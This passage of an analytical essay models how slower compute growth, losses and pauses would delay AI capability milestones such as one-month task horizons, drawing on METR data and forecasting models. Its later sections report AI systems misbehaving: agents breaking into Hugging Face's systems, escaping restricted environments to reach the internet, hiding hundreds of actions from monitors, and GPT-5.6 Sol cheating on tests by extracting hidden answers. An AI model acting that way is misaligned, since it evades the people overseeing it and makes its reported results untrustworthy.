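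The fit is good over about four orders of magnitude, but it doesn't test the more disputed assumption that finding better methods takes compute. Methods barely vary within a model family, so comparing its members can't test this. Whitfill and colleagues do not call the evidence decisive, partly because it comes from only two families. Neither family is made up of the reasoning models that have since set the record horizons.

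### Month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on a projection of spending through 2030 that OpenAI had reportedly made by September 2025. They assumed that spending would keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate after that, and that the amount of compute a dollar buys would keep rising at its historical rate. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's compute stays close to its past trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

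The horizon at 50% reliability reaches one month in 2033 instead of 2029. The horizon at 80% reliability reaches one month seven years later than it would under the old trend.

These delays come from a very sharp slowdown. Suppose the old pace holds until the start of 2028 and the one-month horizon moves from mid-2029 to mid-2033. Progress that would have taken a year and a half then takes five and a half years, so growth has fallen to about 27% of its old rate. Compute that used to quadruple every year would grow about 1.5-fold a year, not much faster than it would if spending stayed flat and chips kept getting cheaper.

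OpenAI has since raised its target to 30 GW by the end of 2030, which implies that its compute will grow about 2.3-fold a year if compute per watt keeps rising by a third annually. Under the proportional rule, a seven-month doubling time would then lengthen to about 12 months, compared with about 26 months after 2028 on the older projection. Whitfill and colleagues call their scenario mainly illustrative, so the rule is more useful than the specific year 2033. They have released a web tool that projects the horizon for any compute path.

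### Why harder milestones slip further

A slowdown delays only the milestones that would have come after it began. The time that was left until a milestone when the slowdown began, divided by the new pace as a fraction of the old one, gives the time it will now take from that point. The grading of AI 2027 uses the same method. More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens at the slower pace. The table uses a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 4 hours, which are METR's approximate figures for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It assumes that both double every four months for a year, and that compute growth then halves.

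| Milestone | Months on the old trend | Months with the slowdown | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-week (40 hours), 50% | 5.3 | 5.3 | 0 |
| One work-month (167 hours), 50% | 13.5 | 15.1 | 2 |
| One work-month (167 hours), 80% | 21.5 | 31.1 | 10 |
| One work-year (2,000 hours), 50% | 27.9 | 43.7 | 16 |

For the same task length and the same slowdown, the delay is two months at 50% reliability and ten months at 80%. In a related result, *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* found that moving from 50% to 80% reliability takes only a few months if horizons keep growing at their recent speed, but about a year at the slower long-run speed.

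For the same reason, a slowdown that starts in 2028 hardly affects forecasts that place the milestone in 2028, and it affects forecasts with late dates most. However, the essay warns against extending the trend much past tasks that take a person one work-month, because AI that can do such tasks would probably speed up AI research.

### Adding researchers and moving compute

An obvious objection to the model is that it leaves out the labour of human researchers. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add this labour to the equation for algorithmic progress, using an earlier estimate for OpenAI that gives it twice the weight of compute. Halving compute growth then slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

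The change is small because OpenAI's staff has grown only about 1.6-fold a year, so even with the larger weight, labour adds little growth compared with compute that quadruples. With exactly fourfold compute growth, the appendix's formula gives 43%. If a shortage of money slows hiring as well as chip purchases, the drop goes back towards 50%.

The drop would be smaller if research labour grew much faster, for example because AI did a growing share of the work. If effective labour also quadrupled every year, even during the slowdown, the drop would be about 34%. If methods improved at the same rate regardless of compute, the drop would be about 26%, because training compute accounts for only about half of the growth in effective compute. The proportional rule is therefore near the top of a range of about a quarter to a half.

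The rule also assumes that training compute and experiment compute grow together. Whitfill and colleagues show that the rule can hold without this assumption if a developer balances the two according to their returns. With their numbers, the developer would split R&D compute almost evenly between them. But another of their appendices assumes that training runs use only a tenth of R&D compute, in line with Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI, so this second justification looks weak.

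A developer could use that imbalance to put off part of the delay. Suppose its R&D compute now doubles every year instead of quadrupling, but it keeps quadrupling the compute for its final runs. After two years, those runs take up 40% of R&D compute instead of 10%, and experiment compute has still grown 2.7-fold. In the model, the horizon's growth over those two years falls by about 31% instead of 50%. The developer couldn't keep this up for long, because in the third year the final runs would take up 80% of R&D compute and experiment compute would have to shrink.

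### Diminishing returns

Even after Whitfill and colleagues adjusted the Llama and Qwen data, the largest models did slightly worse than a straight line predicts. The returns to compute may therefore fall as models grow. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this, the R² rose from 0.949 to 0.972 and the delays became much longer. The delay in reaching a one-week horizon at 50% reliability increased from two years to seven.

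With diminishing returns, each doubling of the horizon takes a larger multiple of effective compute than the one before. A developer whose compute grows quickly can supply those multiples for a while, but one whose compute grows slowly falls further behind with each doubling.

The evidence for such long delays is weak because they come from extending a slight bend in 30 data points to models far larger than Llama 3.1. Whitfill and colleagues treat the result as a robustness check, and note that their main forecast overstates the delay if returns instead rise with scale. Horizon growth has in fact sped up since 2024.

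### Faster doubling since 2024

The seven-month figure comes from METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which suggested that growth might have accelerated in 2024. In January 2026, METR published new estimates from a larger set of 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or more, up from 14 (METR, 2026).

| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Horizon growth per year, new tasks |
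|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6× |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9× |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17× |

The new figure for the period since 2019 still uses the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Part of the change comes from the choice of tasks. The new tasks lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the trend between them steeper. But the old tasks also show faster growth since 2024.

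The proportional rule could explain an 89-day doubling time only if compute growth had also sped up by a factor of 2.2, from about fourfold a year to more than twentyfold. But OpenAI's total compute was still growing only about fourfold a year through 2025. If *γ* is still 0.454, methods must have been improving more than a hundredfold a year, which is hard to believe. More likely, the slope that Whitfill and colleagues measured on Llama and Qwen does not apply to reasoning models.

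The effect of a compute slowdown now depends on where the extra speed came from. In the table, compute growth halves immediately and the horizon again has to rise from 16 to 167 hours.

| Source of the extra speed | Doubling time without and with the slowdown | Months to reach 167 hours | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute has become more productive, and all growth still depends on it | 89 and 177 days | 10 and 20 | 10 |
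| Something that doesn't depend on compute | 89 and 114 days | 10 and 13 | 3 |
| A one-time push that has now ended | 196 and 393 days | 22 and 44 | 22 |

A reader commenting on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argues for the one-time push. Like Ord, the reader thought the quick gains from expanding reinforcement learning might soon run out, in which case they would move the long-run trend forward by less than a year in total.

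METR's January figures roughly agree with that estimate. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, the horizon grew from 3.5 minutes to 320, or 6.5 doublings. The old trend would have produced five. The difference equals about ten months of growth at the old rate, much less than the 89-day figure would imply, because horizons grew slowly in the year after GPT-4.

Evidence from Anthropic counts against the idea that the push has ended. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster scaling of training compute was not the cause, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own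 development?*. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports METR's reasoning that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves AI.)

Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also warned that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow and that the index covers easily verified tasks. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the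 acceleration. That need not contradict METR's statement, which concerned training compute, because spending can also rise through experiments, staff, or AI agents that do research.

The model of Whitfill and colleagues counts training and experiment compute but leaves out the inference compute that those agents use. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of coding agents would have cost $2,400 at list prices in October 2026, up 62% in a month, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*. If such agents now drive part of the progress, that part still depends on chips. A compute slowdown would then delay capabilities by more than the three months in the table's middle row, though possibly by less than ten, since a developer could move chips to its agents from less productive uses.

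### How far away a work-month is

The delay also depends on how many doublings remain, which is hard to estimate because METR can no longer measure the best models' horizons well. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes fitting a curve to each model's success rate on tasks of different lengths. The model's horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The fit works only if the model fails at enough of the long tasks. Since May 2026 the page has warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

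Only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 has an estimated horizon of 12 hours, but *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that the confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.7 doublings apart, or 15 months of progress at a four-month doubling time.

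GPT-5.6 Sol is a more extreme case. When METR (2026) tested it in June, the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon ranges from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scores those attempts. The higher figure is already well past a work-month, but METR considers neither figure reliable.

In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for noise in the task lengths might lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, which is only half a doubling, or two months at the fast pace. The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, added the uncertainty in human completion times to METR's analysis, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error in those times could make the horizons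 2.3 times longer or shorter. If horizons are 2.3 times shorter than METR's figures, a one-work-month horizon is 1.2 doublings further away, and halving compute growth delays it by about 18 months instead of 14.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially but that models do worse on tasks that need judgement. AI models designed evaluations for METR staff, who found none of them useful.

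Data from real work suggest that many more doublings remain. OpenAI reports that in October 2026 its agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Naam calculates from the company's data that the agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, even after he adjusts for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. His figure for Google is nine minutes.

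OpenAI's estimates of task length are not directly comparable with METR's, which come from people new to the task. But if the 80% horizon on real research is 16 minutes, a work-month is 9.3 doublings away instead of 3.4. Those doublings would take about three years at a four-month doubling time, and halving compute growth would add another three. Naam also finds that the horizon on OpenAI's real tasks has grown much more slowly than METR's trend, which would lengthen both the wait and the delay from slower compute growth.

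## Sudden cuts, one-off losses and pauses

The proportional rule applies when compute growth slows and stays slow. Compute can also drop in a day, when an accident destroys chips or a developer halts a training run. The resulting delay in capabilities depends on the size of the drop, but often depends more on what happens to compute afterwards.

### Losses, lasting cuts and stops

Take a developer that keeps only 1/*k* of its compute after an accident and then grows at its old rate. If *g* is the logarithmic growth rate, the developer's compute stays behind its old path by

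$$\frac{\ln k}{g}$$

A developer that quadruples its compute every year doubles it every six months, so losing half sets it back six months. The table gives the delay in months for other losses and growth rates.

| Share of compute lost | Growing 4× a year | Growing 2.5× a year | Growing 1.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| Half | 6 | 9 | 21 |
| 90% | 20 | 30 | 68 |

The same accident causes a longer delay when growth is slow. If the industry's growth slows towards 2030, a fire or earthquake then will set a developer back further than the same event would have in 2026.

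Capabilities fall behind more gradually than compute, because a developer that loses compute keeps the methods it already has. If software efficiency triples every year, a developer that has lost half its compute trains its next model with effective compute a little over three months behind schedule. But it also has less compute for experiments, so its better methods start to arrive late. Under the research equation that Whitfill and colleagues use, the delay gradually grows towards the full six months by which its compute is behind.

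The formula also assumes that compute returns to its earlier growth rate after the loss. After some accidents, deliveries return to their planned level instead, which makes the delay much shorter. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and expects 300 more over the next year. If it loses 50 but still receives all 300, it ends the year with 350 units instead of 400, which puts it about five weeks behind. If the accident also halves its deliveries, perhaps because revenue from the lost chips would have paid for new ones, it ends the year with 200 units and is six months behind.

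The developer falls further behind for as long as a lasting cut continues, so the delay is not a fixed number of months. The same is true of the slower growth that the proportional rule describes.

During a temporary stop, the developer keeps its chips but doesn't train on them. This delays new capabilities by at most about the length of the stop plus the time needed to restart. The delay is usually shorter because new chips keep arriving during the stop.

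### Compute left idle and used later

Suppose a milestone takes a fixed number of training operations, and a developer stops all training today for a time *p*. If the milestone was a time *t* away, it arrives late by

$$\frac{1}{g}\,\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{e^{gp}-1}{e^{gt}}\right)$$

With compute quadrupling every year, the delay in months is as follows.

| Length of the stop | Milestone 3 months away | Milestone 1 year away | Milestone 2 years away |
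|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 6 months | 4.6 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| 1 year | 9.9 | 4.8 | 1.5 |

Unlike slower growth, a temporary stop delays distant milestones less than near ones. If the developer stops for six months from today, it misses only a third of the operations needed for the milestone a year away. By the end of that year it has four times as many chips as today, so it makes up the missing operations in about two months.

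This only works if the developer can use the new chips. Epoch AI thinks developers can add newly acquired chips to a training run already under way, although it takes some engineering. An interrupted run could therefore finish faster than planned once it restarts. If experiments continue during the pause, the developer will also have better methods by then.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) considers how a lab could use the growth of its compute during a pause to do more safety research. Its economic model covers the 18 months that the AI Futures Project expects between the Automated Coder and AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. In the model, a lab's compute doubles every six months, and half of it goes to capability research. If the lab starts that research a year late, its total compute has quadrupled, so it can reach every milestone exactly a year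 late by using only an eighth of its compute for capability research. Gan would have the lab spend the year on safety research and then put much of the spare compute into further safety research.

If the lab goes back to using half its compute instead, it starts to catch up. If research speed doubles when research compute quadruples, as in an example Gan gives, Gan's equations imply that a one-year pause at the start delays the end of the period by only about five months. A regulator who wanted a full year's delay would also have to limit capability research after the pause.

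Opponents of a pause argue that chips would accumulate during it and progress would jump as soon as it ended. They sometimes call this build-up a compute overhang. Critics of this argument answer that AI progress drives investment in chip factories, and even the reopening of nuclear power plants, so a pause would also slow the build-up.

Which side is right probably depends on the length of the pause. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so most of what it had ordered would still arrive during a pause of a few months. In a pause of several years, investors who saw no new models would presumably pay for fewer data centres. If compute stopped growing for the whole pause and then resumed at its old rate, the delay would equal the length of the pause.

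The effect of a pause also depends on how the lab uses its chips in the meantime. In one of the pauses that Gan models, a lab stops its research and uses all its compute to serve customers. That would bring in revenue for more chips, which could make the later catch-up faster.

### Ten times less compute

In 2026, modellers at the AI Futures Project estimated how much progress would slow if a leading company's R&D compute fell tenfold and stayed there. They count the chips that run automated researchers as R&D compute, along with those for training and experiments, and assume that the company cuts all three by the same proportion. Their main equation is

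$$\frac{dE}{dt} = T \times S$$

Here *E* is the effective compute that has gone into the company's best model so far, *T* is the number of training operations per year, and *S* is software efficiency. The company keeps what it has already trained. But a better method only improves operations run after the company finds it, so a company with few chips benefits slowly from new ideas.

Other models, including GATE and the project's own earlier one, calculate effective compute by multiplying current software efficiency by the total number of training operations ever carried out. This becomes a problem when compute falls suddenly. Suppose a company has carried out 100 units of training, which count as 100 units of effective compute, and adds 100 more each year. Its methods become twice as efficient over the next year whether or not its compute falls. At the end of that year, it has 400 units of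 effective compute if it kept training at the same rate and 200 if it stopped, so its effective compute doubles even with no new training.

| How the model treats a tenfold cut | Without the cut | With the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Divides the accumulated total by ten | 400 | 40 |
| Keeps the total and adds a tenth as much to it | 400 | 220 |
| Counts each operation at the efficiency of its time | 244 | 114 |

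The first treatment exaggerates the slowdown because it leaves the company with a worse model than it had on the day of the cut. The second understates the slowdown because it applies better methods to training that finished before those methods existed. Under the second treatment, the company still makes 57% of its normal progress, measured in doublings, compared with 15% in the third row, which follows the modellers' equation.

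### Deriving the slowdown

The growth rate of effective compute is *TS*/*E*. When *T* falls tenfold, this rate immediately falls tenfold. It then partly recovers, because software efficiency at first grows faster than effective compute. Eventually the two grow at the same rate.

Software efficiency in turn grows at a rate proportional to

$$\frac{R}{S^{\,b}}$$

where *R* is research effort and *b* measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, which researchers estimate very differently. When compute falls by a factor *k*, research effort falls by a factor *k*^*e*. The exponent *e* is therefore the elasticity of research effort to compute.

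We can compare the company with an identical one that escaped the cut, each at the moment it reaches a given capability. Both have the same *E* at that point, but the company that took the cut has 1/*k* of the other's training operations and is progressing *N* times more slowly. For its *TS*/*E* to be only *N* times smaller, its software must be *k*/*N* times as efficient as the other's.

That makes its next improvement harder to find, by a factor of (*k*/*N*)^*b*, and it also has *k*^*e* times less research effort. Its software efficiency therefore grows more slowly by the product of the two factors. Because effective compute and software efficiency now grow at the same rate, that product must equal *N*:

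$$N = k^{e}\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^{b} \quad\Rightarrow\quad N = k^{\frac{e+b}{1+b}}$$

With *e* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.8, chosen only as an illustration, a tenfold cut makes progress about six times slower. Other values give the following slowdowns.

| | *b* = 0.3 | *b* = 0.8 | *b* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 0.4 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 6.3 |
| *e* = 0.6 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 7.4 |
| *e* = 0.8 | 7.0 | 7.7 | 8.6 |

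If ideas get harder to find extremely quickly, better methods can't compensate for missing chips, and the slowdown approaches the full factor of ten. If ideas barely get harder to find, only the loss of research effort matters, and the slowdown is close to *k*^*e*.

The modellers also ran the full AI Futures Model, adapted to the new equation, with many combinations of its uncertain inputs. The median slowdown was about sixfold, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. With the inputs at their median estimates, the slowdown stayed between 5.2 and about 6 regardless of how capable AI was when the cut came. In a version where the cut comes two years before the Automated Coder, the median slowdown was about fivefold.

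Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from how fast software efficiency is growing today. The modellers suggest perhaps tenfold a year. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses an estimate that better software alone doubles training efficiency about every 4.5 months, or 6.3-fold a year. Slower progress from the same growth in research effort would mean that ideas get harder to find more quickly. If *b* = 0.8 fits tenfold progress, 6.3-fold progress implies a *b* of about 1 and raises the slowdown from 6.0 to 6.3. With only threefold progress, the slowdown would be about 7. The estimate therefore changes little across the range of growth rates that people usually consider.

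### Six times slower than what?

The sixfold figure compares a company whose compute stays at its old level with one whose compute falls tenfold and stays there. Research labour stays constant in both cases. But compute is growing quickly, so the slowdown compared with the present trend would be much larger.

In an earlier calculation with the project's model, using Kokotajlo's settings at the time, the Automated Coder arrived in 2030. If training and experiment compute stopped growing at the start of 2027, it arrived in 2039, so the freeze alone made the wait from then about four times as long. Cutting compute tenfold at the start of 2027 and then freezing it would multiply that longer wait by roughly another five, putting the Automated Coder decades away. Multiplying the two results is crude, because the earlier calculation let the number of researchers keep growing.

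The effect of a freeze depends heavily on when it starts. If compute stopped growing at the start of 2029 instead, the Automated Coder arrived in March 2031, about a year late, because most of the necessary progress had already happened before the freeze. Getting from the Automated Coder to superintelligence still took four years instead of one and a third.

A reader of the tenfold-cut analysis modelled military strikes and found a similar pattern. In the model, which borrows the AI Futures Project's approach to software efficiency, strikes remove 90% of the leading lab's present and future compute and damage the chip supply chain. The strikes delay superintelligence by about 7.5 years, but by only six months if they come shortly before the superintelligent system would have finished training. The model comes from one person's online post, so the pattern is more useful than the specific estimates.

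Whether compute starts growing again matters even more. A company that loses 90% of its compute and then resumes fourfold annual growth is back at its old level within 20 months. If its compute stays at the lower level, progress that would have taken two years without growth takes about twelve. Forecasters therefore need to know how soon the company can buy more chips before they can say much about the delay.

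The modellers' estimate treats AI development as one continuous training run, but real developers sometimes start again from scratch, for instance to use a new architecture. A fresh start takes much longer with a tenth of the chips, so the modellers think the real slowdown would probably be somewhat larger. But the company might lose less if it protected its most productive use of compute instead of cutting all three uses equally.

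The elasticity is also uncertain. The modellers estimated it by polling AI researchers, and hardly anyone has seen a leading laboratory lose 90% of its compute. The formula also treats it as constant, which may be wrong for such a large change. Researchers would presumably drop their least useful experiments first, so the first halving of compute would hurt less than the last. The modellers consider the assumption of constant elasticity more doubtful today than it would be once AI does most of the research.

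The formula also implies a rebound if somebody later lifts the cut. To reach the same capability as the other company with less compute, the company that was cut has had to develop more efficient methods, 10/6 or about 1.7 times as efficient in the sixfold case. With its old training compute back, it would progress about 1.7 times as fast as the other company did at that level. Any chips that had arrived in the meantime would speed it up further. A government that limited the use of compute but let companies keep buying it should therefore expect unusually fast progress after the limit ended.

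### The 2026 pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 were much smaller events than these. The first came after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment while it strengthened and tested its research environments. In August it announced the pause, its first of any part of AI development over safety concerns, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

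The pause was partial, and OpenAI says it "did not halt all research". Smaller training runs and evaluations continued while the company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. That run stayed on hold until 28 August, though some work resumed earlier under stricter conditions. The pause delayed the affected models, but OpenAI could keep looking for better methods in the meantime.

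OpenAI's September pause was shorter and broader. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. NDTV dates the incident to 2 September, but 20 September fits the length of the pause better. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, after 11 days. The company did not announce the resumption until 23 October, so an outside forecaster could have believed for three weeks that the pause was still going on.

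Because the September pause included internal use, it probably affected research as well as training. OpenAI's researchers rely heavily on AI agents, though they could presumably still use older models. During the pause, the company also used some of its chips for security work, running teams of agents to look for ways out of its restricted environments. OpenAI reported that its researchers' use of coding agents rose 62% in October, which may partly be a rebound from the pause.

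The two pauses lasted 25 days in total and could have delayed AI capabilities by roughly that long at most, not counting time lost to restarting and the longer hold on the largest run. For a milestone a year away, the formula for temporary stops gives a delay of less than a week. No published forecast of AI capabilities is precise enough to show a difference of that size.

The safeguards OpenAI added may cause a longer delay than the pauses did. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the inference compute it covers, which includes reinforcement learning with tools for the more capable models. If all of OpenAI's R&D compute needed 20% more chips for the same work, the effect would equal losing a sixth of that compute. At fourfold annual growth, the delay would be about seven weeks. The true delay is shorter because the monitoring covers only part of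 OpenAI's R&D compute.

OpenAI also barred internet access during frontier training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The ban doesn't reduce compute, but it may make some training less useful, such as practice on tasks that involve live websites. Nobody outside the company can tell yet how large this effect is.

Anthropic also paused some of its training for safety reasons in 2026. METR's October assessment still found that the company's benchmark scores had grown almost twice as fast since October 2025 as before. The pause could still have delayed progress by a few weeks, which would be hard to see in a trend measured over a year.

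More pauses are quite possible. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their restricted environments and reach the internet. The AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research separately found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, The Straits Times reports. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

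If short stops became routine, their effect would resemble a one-off loss. A developer that had to halt training for a third of the time would get a third less computation from its chips. With compute growing fourfold a year, it would settle about three and a half months behind its old path. The delay would keep growing only if the stops took up a growing share of its time.

A coordinated slowdown could have a much larger effect than OpenAI's two-week pause in August. OpenAI called the pause evidence that it was "pacing model development", and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that it was important to start building tools to coordinate such pacing across laboratories and countries. An agreement that held compute at a fixed level for years would be a lasting cut. The AI Futures Project's calculation for a freeze in 2027 suggests that such an agreement could delay the Automated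 Coder by most of a decade.

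## Whether better algorithms can make up for missing compute

Suppose governments froze AI developers' compute but let research continue. If researchers kept finding better methods as fast as before, software efficiency would still triple every year, by one common estimate. Effective compute at a company like OpenAI would then take 25 months to grow tenfold, compared with about 11 months today. But if each better method takes more compute to find than the last, as the proportional rule assumes, each would also take longer to find.

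AI systems might also take over AI research and speed it up so much that progress accelerated without any new chips. Forecasters call this a software intelligence explosion. Whitfill and colleagues assume no such explosion, so their rule applies only until one begins. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports that experts at a workshop reached no consensus on how quickly AI research would be automated or how much that would matter.

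### How fast methods are improving

Researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly, so they usually take the growth in capabilities, subtract the part that extra training compute explains, and attribute the rest to better methods. These estimates vary widely.

| What the estimate covers | Growth in software efficiency per year |
|---|---|
| Pre-training of small models | 1.5× |
| Pre-training of the largest models | 2.5× |
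| Matching GPT-2 at predicting text, 2019–2026 | 2.5× |
| Pre-training of language models in general | 3× |
| All of training, 2025 estimate | 3.5× |
| All of training, 2026 estimate | 10× |

These figures come from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which collects earlier estimates. The highest is from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

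The estimates differ partly because those for pre-training leave out the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. They also differ because data on recent models' compute is missing, and a wrong guess about a model's compute leads to a wrong estimate of how efficient its methods are.

Some of this algorithmic progress may come from better training data. Cunningham and colleagues cite an essay by Beren Millidge that attributes most algorithmic progress to data. They think filtering pre-training text gives a one-time gain, but that AI could help create new reinforcement learning tasks for much longer. A compute freeze might not slow that work much, except where models have to generate the data.

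### What more researchers can do with the same chips

How much AI researchers could achieve during a freeze depends on how easily labour can replace compute. Economists often use a formula in which the speed of research, *Y*, depends on compute *K* and labour *L*:

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

Here both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight, and *ρ* sets how easily one can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − *ρ*). If it is below 1, adding labour alone can raise research speed only up to a limit. In the table, compute stays fixed while labour increases.

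| Elasticity of substitution | Speed with 10× labour | Speed with 1,000× labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3× | 270× | None |
| 1 | 3.2× | 32× | None |
| 0.83 | 2.8× | 10× | 32× |
| 0.71 | 2.4× | 4.9× | 5.7× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |

Ten times the labour makes research about four times as fast if labour and compute substitute easily, and less than twice as fast if they don't. With a thousand times the labour, the two speeds differ by more than a factor of a hundred. Data on today's AI assistants, which multiply labour by a small factor, are therefore weak evidence of how much millions of AI researchers could speed up research.

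Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines an argument that applies an estimate from American manufacturing to AI research. The elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in manufacturing is about 0.7, and the same value in AI research would limit the speed-up to about sixfold. Other economic estimates imply limits from twofold to about a hundredfold.

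Forethought thinks these numbers understate what AI labour could do. They come from industries where the ratio of labour to capital changed only about twofold, and they measure the effect of having more workers rather than smarter or faster ones. Over longer periods the elasticity tends to be closer to 1, because firms find new ways to use whatever they have plenty of. AI researchers might reorganise their work this way in days or weeks.

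Forethought also considers a ceiling below ten implausible, given how much an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers could improve. This is weaker support because, as Forethought acknowledges, someone who thinks compute is the main constraint would accept the low ceiling. Forethought's preferred range for *ρ*, from −0.2 to 0, puts the ceiling at 32 or higher.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor in AI research. They used 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers in that period, so they looked at how far each company shifted from staff to compute in response.

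Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution between labour and compute of 2.58, which means that labour can easily replace compute. But as models grow, useful experiments may have to grow too. When they counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, the estimate fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

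Neither result is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third as large as training compute. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on experiments and related work as on final training runs in 2024.

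### Why progress might run out

The sceptics' argument starts from the fact that AI research is empirical. Researchers can design an experiment better, stop it early if it fails, or run it on a smaller model, but they still have to run experiments. Even when those experiments are as efficient as possible, each new idea takes more of them than the last, because researchers found the easy ideas first.

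Many methods also pay off only in large models, as the difference between small and large models in the first table suggests. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

$$\text{capability} = \min(A, T) \times T$$

*A* is the quality of the methods and *T* is training compute. If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising *A* further, to 1,000, adds no capability until the developer gets more compute. AI researchers could therefore develop many excellent methods that nobody has enough chips to use.

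One crux of the debate, according to Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, is whether the most important algorithmic advances show their value only in large training runs. If they do, researchers can't find them with small experiments, however many they run.

AI may also improve some parts of training much more than others. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of a training run and AI makes one of them ten times cheaper. The cost falls to 55%, so training becomes 1.8 times as efficient, and further work on the same process can't raise that above 2. Cunningham and colleagues expect such gains to cause growth spurts that end when the neglected process accounts for most of the cost.

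Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that the difficulty of doing research in parallel would limit progress even with plenty of chips. Two teams that do the same research produce one discovery, so more researchers help only if they can divide the work, learn from one another's results and combine what they find. Some steps in an experiment also have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once but don't make each one finish sooner.

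Trammell expects a large one-time gain in how many AI systems can usefully do research together, because they can share code and logs without years of training. After that, the tools for coordinating them must improve too. If the tools improve as fast as the number of AI systems grows, coordination doesn't hold back the acceleration of progress. If they improve more slowly, progress may still accelerate, but later, or it may only settle at a faster steady rate. Past growth rates can't show which will happen, because human research teams never grew fast enough to test it.

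*Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, makes a less formal version of the argument. It predicts that adding agents and compute will produce more repetition and friction, and that in hindsight progress will look closer to linear than exponential.

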